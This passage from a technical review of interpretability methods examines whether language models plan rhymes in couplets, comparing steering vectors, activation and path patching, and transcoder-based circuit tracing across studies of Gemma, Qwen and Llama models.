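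The multiplier of 1.5 makes the first problem worse because it can push activations beyond the range seen in ordinary text. Results with a multiplier of 1 are more convincing because the average steered activation then matches the target family's natural average. Maar and colleagues say that a multiplier of 1 often works, but their main comparison uses 1.5.

The autoencoder provides some evidence that the steered information occurs naturally. Without steering, Gemma2-9B's feature for -ight words is active on the cue word and again at the newline token after the first line. It is not active at the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. The steering vector thus resembles something the model produces by itself when a plan would be useful. However, this is one feature in one model, and a feature can be active without affecting the output.

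Picking the best layer and position makes steering look more effective than it is, because the highest of the 124 noisy results for Gemma3-27B (62 layers at two positions) will be inflated by chance. The paper doesn't describe using a separate set of lines to make this choice. But the bias should be small. A rate measured on 1,000 independent completions has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, and the largest of 124 purely random errors with that spread would be about 4 points. The bias could be somewhat larger because the 1,000 completions come from only 20 lines, but it can't explain why steering nearly matches a model's normal rhyming rate.

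More importantly, selection means that a success shows only that steering works somewhere in the model. All 23 models can be steered, but this doesn't show that they hold the rhyme in the same place, and they may pass the test for different reasons.

### When steering fails

A failed attempt to steer a model is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reports that difference-of-means vectors could not redirect rhymes in Gemma-2-2B. Jacopin tried 120 pairs of rhyme groups at seven strengths, with three samples for each, and the target word never became the model's most likely next word. The same kind of vector did work for facts. A vector for the difference between "France" and "Germany" moved the model from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%. Jacopin first concluded that only interventions on finer-grained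 features can reveal rhyme planning, but a July 2026 revision cites Maar and colleagues and limits the claim to the six methods tested.

The scoring is part of the explanation. Jacopin points out that a word's probability can rise from one in a hundred million to 48% without the word coming first, so a large effect would be counted as a failure. The vectors also added a new rhyme without suppressing the old one. Maar and colleagues sampled whole lines and accepted any word in the rhyme family, which is a much easier test to pass.

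The location probably mattered as well. Jacopin added the vectors at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme was due, and reported that activations there barely differed between prompts with different rhymes. If so, subtracting the averages would leave little rhyme information to steer with. By contrast, the activation at the cue word, which ends the first line, must contain enough information to identify that word, so Jacopin's result is compatible with successful steering there.

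Steering vectors also fail on tasks unrelated to planning. Braun and colleagues tested difference-of-means vectors on Llama2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's attitudes and behaviour. The average effect was in the intended direction however the vectors were built. But steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the individual questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

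Steering vectors worked best when the differences between pairs of examples pointed in similar directions and the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. When the differences pointed in many directions, their average represented none of them well. A model could plan a rhyme this way, perhaps with a different direction for every word, and difference-of-means steering would miss it. High success rates make this unlikely for rhyme families in the larger models, but it could explain the weaker effect on single words.

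How well steering works also depends on what the model already does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on the causes of these failures, describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which vectors generalised best to new prompts when the model already showed the target behaviour without steering. The couplet results fit this finding, since the models that rhymed worst were also the hardest to steer. The base version of Gemma3-1B may steer poorly because its plan is weak, or just because it seldom rhymes.

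Finally, a plan may exist in more than one place. Suppose a later position takes half of its rhyme information from the cue word and half from the newline. Steering only the newline moves the mixture half the distance from the old rhyme to the new one with a multiplier of 1, and three quarters of the distance with a multiplier of 1.5. The model may still produce the old rhyme in either case. An experimenter who sees no effect could then conclude that the newline holds no plan, when it supplies half of the rhyme information. Steering both positions would reveal the cue word's contribution, but it would also change the cue.

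## Whether an intervention changes a plan or only the cue

An intervention at the cue word can redirect a rhyme even in a model that doesn't plan. Suppose a model ignores rhyme until it has to choose the last word of the second line. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," it chooses each word for its meaning alone and reaches "and hoped that dawn would soon be". An attention head attends to "fright" and retrieves its sound only at this point, and the model picks "bright".

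If an experimenter replaces the activation at "fright" with the one that "fear" would have produced, the model writes the same words as before until the last one. The head then retrieves the new sound from the same position, and the line ends in "here". An experimenter counting rhymes would record a success, even though the model never represented the ending before reaching it.

Hanna and Ameisen describe a real mechanism much like this in the larger Qwen-3 models, which begin the second line of a couplet with little planning. Partway through the line, features that signal that the line is about to end become active. They make the model attend to the end of the first line and bring the rhyme sound forward, so that a couplet whose first line ends in "stayed" finishes with "laid". When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model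 produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while it normally rhymes about 60% of the time. But the new words leading up to the rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

The table compares a model that only looks back with two models that plan. One stores the rhyme at the cue word and uses it throughout the second line, and the other stores it at the newline.

| Intervention | Looks back at the cue when the rhyme is due | Keeps a plan at the cue word | Keeps a plan at the newline |
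|---|---|---|---|
| Change the cue word's activation in an early layer | New rhyme | New rhyme | New rhyme |
| Change the newline's activation | Old rhyme | Old rhyme | New rhyme |
| Stop the second line from attending to the cue word | No rhyme | No rhyme | Old rhyme |

A model that looks back and a model that plans at the cue word respond identically to all three interventions. These interventions locate the rhyme information, but they don't show when the model starts using it.

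### What an effect at the newline adds

In a couplet whose first line ends in "fright", replacing the newline activation with one from the newline after "fear" may make the second line end in "appear". If it does, the transplanted activation must contain rhyme information that later computation can use. The replacement leaves the word "fright" and its activations unchanged, so a model that used only the cue word would still rhyme with "fright".

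This is better evidence than an effect at the cue word, but it doesn't prove planning. The newline may contain only a copy of the cue's sound, which the model doesn't use until the rhyme is due. The model would then still be improvising, and changing the newline would change only the copied cue.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. For "fright" and "fear", the procedure is as follows:

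1. Run the model on the donor line, "She felt a sudden sense of fear,", and save the activation at one position in one layer.
2. Run the model on the original line, which ends in "fright". At the same position and layer, overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue. Deeper layers at that position, and all later positions that attend to it there, now work with the donor's activation.
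4. Sample several second lines and count how many rhyme with "fear".

If h(ℓ, i) is the activation at position i after layer ℓ, the intervention is simply

h_original(ℓ, i) ← h_donor(ℓ, i)

A patch transfers everything at that position, whereas a steering vector adds an averaged difference between rhyme families. A patch also needs no multiplier, because the inserted vector comes from an ordinary run.

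Ma and Rui used five pairs of lines that differ only in the cue word: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, and fright and fear. The words in each pair have similar meanings, so a change of subject is unlikely to explain a new rhyme. As printed, the prompts include the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which leaves the model fewer words in which to prepare for the rhyme.

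In this design, the two lines are identical up to the cue word, so if the experimenter replaces the cue word's activation in every layer, later positions receive almost exactly what they would have received from the donor line. The exception is the word's starting vector, which the first layer still reads. The experiment is then nearly equivalent to typing "fear" instead of "fright", and the model rhymes with "fear" about as often as it ordinarily does when given that word.

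### How path patching works

Patching a position shows that it matters but not how its information travels. Path patching changes the information sent along one route while leaving the other routes unchanged. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the technique to study how attention heads in GPT-2 affect one another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of routes through a network.

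They explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer. The output for an input x is

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. To test the route through both layers, the experimenter changes only the x that passes through f₀ and then f₁.

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples its own. An original input of 1 gives 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. A donor input of 2 would make f₀ produce 4 instead of 2. Replacing the output of f₀ everywhere gives 3 × (4 + 1) + 4 + 1 = 20. Replacing it only where f₁ reads it gives 3 × (4 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 18. The full replacement therefore raises the output by 8, with 6 coming through f₁ and 2 directly from f₀.

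Ma and Rui wanted to test the route from the cue word, through a few attention heads, to the newline and then to the second line. They did this in two stages:

1. Run the original line with only the cue word's activation replaced by the donor's, and save what each candidate head writes to the newline.
2. Run the original line again with the cue word unchanged, but insert the saved outputs of the selected heads at the newline. Then let the model write the second line.

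In the second stage, the donor's rhyme can enter only through those heads at the newline. In the first stage, as Ma and Rui describe it, they did not hold the other components fixed, so a head's saved output can also reflect changes that reached it through earlier heads.

### Results in 14 models

Ma and Rui patched the cue word and the newline separately in every layer of 14 models, sampling 20 second lines for each of the five pairs. They also patched all layers at once, which gave these rates for the donor's rhyme:

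| Model | Cue word | Newline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% (1–7) |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% (1–7) |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% (0–5) |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% (0–5) |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% (57–75) |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% (1–7) |
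| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% (0–4) |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% (0–4) |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% (1–7) |

Patching the cue word in all layers is nearly the same as changing the word, so the first column of results mostly measures how well the models rhyme. Qwen3 0.6B hardly ever produces the donor's rhyme even with the cue replaced, so we can't tell from its low rate at the newline whether it stores a plan there. In models that usually follow the cue, a rate near zero at the newline is evidence against a plan stored there.

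The printed newline intervals exclude zero for Gemma-3-27B, five Qwen3 models and two Llama-3 models, although the paper's caption lists only Gemma-3-27B. This is little evidence that the other seven models plan, because a Wilson interval, the type used here, excludes zero whenever at least one of the 100 lines has the donor's rhyme, and a model will sometimes produce that rhyme by chance. The intervals are also calculated as if the 100 lines were independent, but 20 lines come from each pair, and all seven of Qwen3 14B's successes could have come from a single pair. Ma and Rui's main conclusion still holds, because Gemma-3-27B's rate of 67% is far above that of any other model.

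When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the effect of patching the newline peaked at 63% in layer 33. The effect of patching the cue word was strong in early layers and dropped sharply around layer 30, as the newline effect rose. They call this a handoff. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the cue word worked throughout, and patching the newline had almost no effect in any layer.

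The drop at the cue word is as informative as the rise at the newline. If an experimenter changes the cue word only after layer 30, the newline has already received the old rhyme, and the couplet seldom uses the new one. The second line must therefore depend little on what the cue position contains in deeper layers, though it could still depend on the cue position in earlier layers.

Five pairs are too few to estimate the size of the effect well. The rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the 95% interval for the average, accounting for this variation, is 48% to 78%. It is more certain that the effect exists, because Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors for ten rhyme schemes and again found newline effects only in Gemma-3-27B among the three largest models. Steering at the newline in that model produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of completions across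 layers 30 to 40. This rate may be higher because the steering vectors were multiplied by 1.5, which can outweigh rhyme information that still comes from the cue.

The controls using zeros and an unrelated sentence were run at the cue word. The best control for the newline is the neighbouring comma token. Patching the comma in Gemma-3-27B had almost no effect in any layer, so the newline result doesn't hold for every token near the end of the line.

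### The heads that fill the newline

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time between layers 27 and 45 had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by the strength of their attention from the newline to the cue word and replaced several together. Replacing the top three, which give the cue word between 95% and 99% of their attention, still did almost nothing. Replacing the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the donor's rhyme in 46% of completions.

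The sudden rise probably occurs because several heads carry the same information. When one of them supplies "-ear" and the others still supply "-ight", the model keeps the old rhyme. An experimenter who tested only single heads would have concluded that none of them mattered.

Two-stage path patching of the same five heads gave 57%, about 90% of the 63% obtained by replacing the newline's whole activation in the best layer. Patching random sets of heads or a control set chosen in relation to the comma had no effect, and neither did replacing MLP outputs at the newline. These controls support the claim that attention moves the rhyme to the newline.

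The 90% figure is uncertain. The stricter test recovered more than the simpler one (57% against 46%), though one would expect it to recover less. This may just be noise from using five pairs. Ma and Rui note that the confidence interval for the recovered share extends above 100%. The rate also fell to 32% when they included 15 heads, so adding heads doesn't necessarily recover more of the plan.

### Gemma2-9B and the way into the second line

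Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma2 models, but Maar and colleagues found that newline steering had a pronounced effect in both Gemma2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, with or without instruction tuning. It worked slightly less well than steering at the cue word. They suggest that some rhyme information bypasses the newline and goes directly from the cue word to the second line.

So the result of one model in 14 depends partly on which models Ma and Rui chose. Size also explains the effect poorly, because Gemma2-9B shows it with a third as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, while the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show nothing comparable. Both models with a clear effect come from Google's Gemma series, but neither paper identifies what in the models' design or training causes it.

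Sparse autoencoder features fit this pattern. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B both have a feature for "-ight" words, but only the one in Gemma2-9B was more active at the newline than on words from another rhyme family.

They also traced how rhyme information moves from the end of the first line to the second line in Gemma2-9B. They steered at the newline in layer 27 and looked for points in the second line where this strongly changed the model's predictions. At each point, they removed the steering and inserted only the outputs that two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, had produced under steering.

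For example, after "And stood for years, enduring", the normal model prefers "every trick" and the steered model prefers "sun and rain". Maar and colleagues measured this preference as the difference between the scores for the first tokens of the two continuations. The difference was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads changed. The heads therefore recovered

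(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the steering effect. In the other three couplets they recovered 59%, 93% and 66%. The 66% wasn't enough to change the model's preference, since the original continuation still had the higher score.

Both heads attend to the cue word as well as the newline throughout the second line, but what they retrieve makes a large difference only at some points, usually towards the end. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn this information into predictions of particular words. The two heads contribute little to question answering, where a head in layer 39 seems to matter more.

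The five heads in Gemma-3-27B bring the rhyme to the newline, while these two heads in Gemma2-9B carry it into the second line. Each study found half of a possible route, in a different model. The Gemma2-9B results also provide evidence about timing, because the choice between "every" and "sun" comes before the rhyme is due. The model in the worked case ignores rhyme until the last word, so its choice at that point could not depend on the rhyme. However, this evidence comes from four couplets, examined where steering had a large effect.

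### When nothing happens at the newline

A failed intervention at the newline is informative only if the same intervention succeeds at a position where it should work. The first version of Jacopin's paper claimed to have reproduced the newline effect reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku in small open models. The July 2026 revision corrects this. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the intervention worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and the revision describes the newline as causally inert.

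In one example, the third line of a poem ended in "about" and the prompt stopped at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the "-out" rhyme and inserted a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 45.7% when the feature was inserted at the last token and stayed near one in 20 million when it was inserted anywhere else.

Improvisation also predicts an effect immediately before the rhyme. The test found no effect at the cue word, "about", even though that position must contain information about the word's sound. So a lack of effect at the newline can't show that the newline is unused. The revision also cites further experiments at the newline, which Jacopin plans to report separately. Ma and Rui's negative results are easier to interpret because the same kind of patch worked at the cue word in most of their models.

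Even those results don't rule out a smaller contribution from the newline, but they show that it can't override the cue in most of these models.

### Does the model use what the experimenter inserted?

Inserted activations may also work in ways the model never uses by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a small network in which adding the difference between two average activations reverses a decision by activating a unit that no natural input activates.

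A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit switches on only if the two numbers in an activation add up to more than 2.2. Lines with the new rhyme give (2, 0) or (0, 2), and lines with the old rhyme give (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the sum is never more than 2 and the unit stays off. The difference between the two averages is (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying it by 1.5 and adding it to (1, 0) gives (1.75, 0.75), which adds up to 2.5 and switches the unit on. If this unit affects the rhyme, steering will appear to work, but through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary couplets.

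*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows a related problem with patching a single direction instead of a whole activation. The direction may combine a component that varies between prompts without affecting the output and a component that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching the direction then uses the variation in the first component to activate the second.

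Ma and Rui's patches partly avoid both problems because they replace the whole activation with one from a real run. The vector is therefore not exaggerated, and its components are not artificially combined. The context is still unnatural, because the activation at the newline after "fright" now comes from a "fear" line.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for signs of such hidden mechanisms in ordinary models, using tasks on verb agreement and pronouns. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units being active outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of intervention on verb agreement, but that method searches for an effective direction after the experimenter has excluded the direction that carries the genuine signal. The low rates are reassuring about ordinary patches, but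 the check is unreliable when every unit stays within its usual range and only their combination is unnatural, as might happen with a "fear" newline after "fright". Liu and Chen also didn't test rhymes or Gemma models.

Removing information instead of inserting it avoids most of this difficulty. Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma-3-27B from attending to the cue word, to the newline, or to both. The model could still rhyme well when only one was blocked, but not when both were. The block on the cue word presumably applied only to the second line, because otherwise the newline could not have received the rhyme from it.

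Gemma-3-27B still rhymes well when the cue word is blocked, and the only rhyme information at the newline in that case is what the model put there itself. The model can therefore use its own newline activation, and the patching effect is not just a product of the insertion. But the newline isn't necessary, since the model also rhymes well without it. Two results suggest that the newline is more than a backup for when the cue is unavailable. Ma and Rui's patches at the newline usually overrode an intact cue word. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, which checks whether a line's own words lead to its rhyme, gave the highest scores when neither position was blocked.

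### The cue word as the place of the plan

Maar and colleagues take successful steering at the cue word as evidence that the planned rhyme is represented there. On this view, Qwen3 and Llama-3 also plan, but they don't copy the plan to the newline. Ma and Rui describe the same models as conditioning on the cue word throughout generation. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model could condition on a plan it worked out at the cue word.

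A model could plausibly plan at the cue word itself. By the time the second line begins, the model has processed the cue word through all its layers, and the deeper layers could contain the rhyme sound or even some candidate words. Every later position can attend to the cue word as easily as to the newline, so there is no obvious need to move the plan there. Neither Maar and colleagues' definition of planning nor Hanna and Ameisen's requires the plan to have a separate token. A test that accepts only newline effects would miss any model that plans at the cue word.

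Maar and colleagues' steering vectors also change less than a patch does, because they mainly change the rhyme sound. If adding such a vector at the cue word changes words well before the rhyme, the model must be using the sound early, which the look-back model in the worked case would not do.

Steering at the cue word typically works best in lower layers, where the activation still mostly identifies the word. Ma and Rui print one example of a successful cue-word patch for each of their five pairs, and four of the five come from layers 0 to 2. Patching there is close to replacing the word in the prompt. A plan should be something the model has computed from the cue, such as a set of possible endings, and these early-layer effects don't show that it has computed one.

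Steering at the cue word would therefore work if all 23 of Maar and colleagues' models planned, but also if most of them used the cue only when the rhyme was due. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the intermediate words, because only a model that uses the rhyme early can choose those words to suit it.

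## How circuit tracing works

Circuit tracing tries to describe the computation that connects an activation to the text, which patching and steering don't show. A researcher picks a token the model produced, such as the "an" in "an accountant", and works backwards to find which internal components raised its score and what activated those components. The token can come before the target word, so the researcher can look directly for a plan's effect on earlier words.

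Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph, which shows how much each token of the prompt and each internal component contributed to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which researchers have since used to look for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-3.

### Why neurons are hard to read

In its simplest form, an MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the layer's neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so they make poor nodes for a graph even though they are the obvious choice. For example, a neuron's activity at the end of "Someone who handles financial records is" may have nothing to do with accountants.

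The usual explanation is superposition. A model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

Sparse autoencoders separate these concepts, but their features are hard to connect into a circuit. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) points out that such a feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A researcher tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP would have to account for all of them. The paper instead uses a transcoder, a network that learns to compute the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder replaces the whole layer, so the researcher no longer needs to trace effects through the MLP's neurons.

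### Inside a transcoder

Let x be the input to an MLP and y its output. A transcoder computes a long vector z and then an approximation ŷ of the output:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each number in z is the activation of one feature. A row of W_enc determines which inputs activate the feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the vector that the feature adds to the output when it is active. The function f is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features in each layer.

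Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the transcoder. A common loss, for features that cannot be negative, is

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the output. The second penalises feature activity, so the transcoder learns to use few features at a time. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The penalty helps to separate concepts, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, which are (1, 0) for law, (0, 1) for finance and (0.7, 0.7) for medicine. A transcoder with features for law and finance can reconstruct the medicine vector by activating both at 0.7, for a total activity of 1.4. With a separate feature for medicine, it needs a total activity of only 1. Training therefore favours adding that feature if the concept is common enough to justify it.

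The transcoders described so far are per-layer transcoders, with a separate one for each MLP. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder instead. Its features still read from one layer, but each can contribute to the reconstructed outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction for layer ℓ is then

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) z(k)

and training minimises the errors of all layers together:

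L = Σ_ℓ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · z_i(ℓ))

Here W_dec,i(ℓ) contains all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer ℓ, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is closer to a count of the active features than to a sum of their activations. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

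Cross-layer transcoders take more compute to train than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, but they produce graphs with shorter paths. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 for cross-layer and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

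The shorter graph can also misrepresent the model. In the same example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. If the model really does this, the cross-layer graph is wrong to omit it. Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3, while Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the numbers of steps in their graphs are not directly comparable.

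### Rebuilding the model for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with transcoders and call the result a replacement model. Its output often differs from the original model's because errors in one layer affect the next. In their best result, on an 18-layer research model, the two models' most likely next tokens matched in 50% of cases. They tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

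To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the transcoders' errors on that prompt. Suppose an MLP's output at one position is (3.0, 1.0) and the transcoder gives (2.6, 1.1). The difference, (0.4, −0.1), becomes an error term that they add back as a constant. With such a term at every layer and position, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Even badly trained transcoders would match after this correction, though with larger error terms, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

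The next step removes the remaining nonlinearities between features. They occur where attention heads compute their weights and in normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer uses it. Ameisen and colleagues record the attention weights and the divisors on the prompt, then treat them as fixed numbers. In the resulting model, which they call the local replacement model, information passes from one feature to the next only through additions and multiplications by constants. The only nonlinear step left is the function that determines whether a feature is active.

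### Direct and indirect effects

The direct effect of a source s on a target t is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The weight depends on how well the source's decoder vector, after travelling through the model, matches the target's encoder vector. The weight sums over all routes that do not pass through another feature. Some stay at one position in the residual stream, and others go through attention heads.

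For instance, suppose an "-ight" feature at the cue word "fright" has an activation of 4, and the target is a similar feature at the newline. The first of two heads gives the cue word an attention weight of 0.9 and transforms the "-ight" vector so that its match with the target is 0.5. For the second head, these numbers are 0.2 and 0.25. The total weight is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the direct effect is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

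One backward pass through the model finds all the direct effects on a target. The program starts with the target's encoder vector, or with the vector for an output token, and calculates how a small change at each earlier point would affect the target. It then multiplies each sensitivity by that source's output to get the edge. Because everything between source and target is linear, the edges into a feature add up to the input to its nonlinearity, apart from a constant bias.

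The next example uses invented numbers for the end of the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The example has a feature for "accountant", a feature for contexts that need an article, and a "say an" feature that promotes the token "an". An error term also contributes to the score of "an", and the biases are zero.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Target | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
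| Accountant | 4 | 0.1 | Token "an" | 0.4 |
| Accountant | 4 | 0.5 | "Say an" | 2.0 |
| Article needed | 2 | 0.5 | "Say an" | 1.0 |
| "Say an" | 3 | 0.6 | Token "an" | 1.8 |
| Error term | – | – | Token "an" | 0.8 |

The "say an" feature receives 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0. This is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the feature has an activation of 3. The accountant feature affects "an" in two ways:

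- directly, by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4
- through "say an", by 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2

Together these make 1.6 of the total score of 3.0.

An effect through "say an" is better evidence that the model uses the noun to select the article than a direct effect is. The accountant feature's decoder vector might happen to resemble the vector for "an", which would make "an" slightly more likely whenever the feature was active. Hanna and Ameisen separated the two effects by multiplying the activations of planning features by five, once with all other features free to respond and once with them frozen.

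In the invented example, the fivefold increase raises the accountant feature from 4 to 20. With "say an" frozen, the score of "an" rises by 16 × 0.1 = 1.6. If "say an" can change, the score rises by another 16 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.8, for a total of 6.4. In Qwen-3, too, the effect was much weaker with the other features frozen, so the direct route cannot explain the whole effect.

### Pruning the graph and naming its parts

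A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the program keeps only the parts that most influence the output. It takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix of edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example, the accountant feature's share of the influence on "an" is 0.4/3.0 + (1.8/3.0) × (2.0/3.0), or 53%. The article feature has 20% and the error term has 27%. The default settings keep the fewest nodes that account for 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

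The settings affect how much of the computation a reader sees. For one prompt about an acronym, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% enlarged the graph from 55 to 236 nodes. A feature can also strongly influence the output "an" without explaining why the model preferred it to "a", if it promotes both words equally. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that such features contribute much of the influence in their graphs, which would help explain why planning features account for only a small share of it.

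Researchers then label each remaining feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and checking which tokens it promotes and which other features it connects to. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and features in late layers often promote particular tokens. Features in middle layers are harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

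Finally, they group features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". For an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, the model had to complete the acronym after its first letter, N. Three features were active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. They grouped the three because only the word's first letter mattered for this task. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked well enough for all the mechanisms they wanted to show.

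### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it only suggests how the original model works. To test the suggestion, researchers change a feature's activation and run the original model. If z is the original vector of feature activations and z′ is the edited one, they add

Δ = W_dec (z′ − z)

to the MLP's output. Setting the accountant feature to zero means subtracting four times its decoder vector. The invented graph predicts that the score of "an" will then fall by 1.6.

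Setting a feature to zero often has little effect, so Ameisen and colleagues often set features to a negative multiple of their original activation. They think stronger interventions are necessary because a group of features captures only part of a mechanism. But large changes can take the model outside its normal range, as with exaggerated steering vectors. They can also make simple predictions from the graph fail. For example, if the accountant feature goes from 4 to −4, adding up the linear effects predicts a fall of 3.2. But the input to "say an" would be −1, and ReLU would stop the feature at zero, so the actual fall would be 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6.

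Some successful tests are uninformative. Ameisen and colleagues usually keep the attention weights fixed during an intervention and hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. Within those layers, suppressing one feature must change the next as the graph predicts, because the same weights determine both the edge and the result. The later effects are the real test of the graph. Suppressing "accountant" should weaken "say an", which should make the model less likely to write "an".

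For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important check. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They had more freedom in choosing which layers to intervene on, since Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect.

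Anyone with a suitable open model can carry out these steps with *circuit-tracer*, a free software library. Given a model and trained transcoders, it computes the graph, displays it in a browser for labelling, and lets the user change feature values and see how the output changes. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it during a fellowship at the company. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report on the website Neuronpedia that researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations have replicated and extended the method.

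### How closely the replacement follows the model

Ameisen and colleagues measured the quality of their transcoders partly by the number of features active on each token and the normalised reconstruction error. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active and an error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

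Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of readable features instead of error terms. The completeness score measures what share of the inputs to important nodes comes from features or prompt tokens, so partly explained nodes get partial credit. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report that, with 10 million features, cross-layer transcoders score 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while per-layer transcoders score 0.78 and 0.37. The gap between the two types is larger on replacement because a long chain has more places where an error term can enter.

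Neither score shows whether the original model uses the same mechanisms. To test this more directly, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the resulting changes in later features with the influence predicted by the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects were in the same order.

The local replacement model's predictions were less reliable further from the intervention. One layer later, the changes in the local replacement model and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the changes differed even more in size than in direction. A plan may affect the output only after many layers, so each long path in a graph needs to be tested separately.

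Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even those examples capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate relies on the researchers' judgement of when they understood something, so it doesn't measure how often that understanding was correct.

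### Where the method fails

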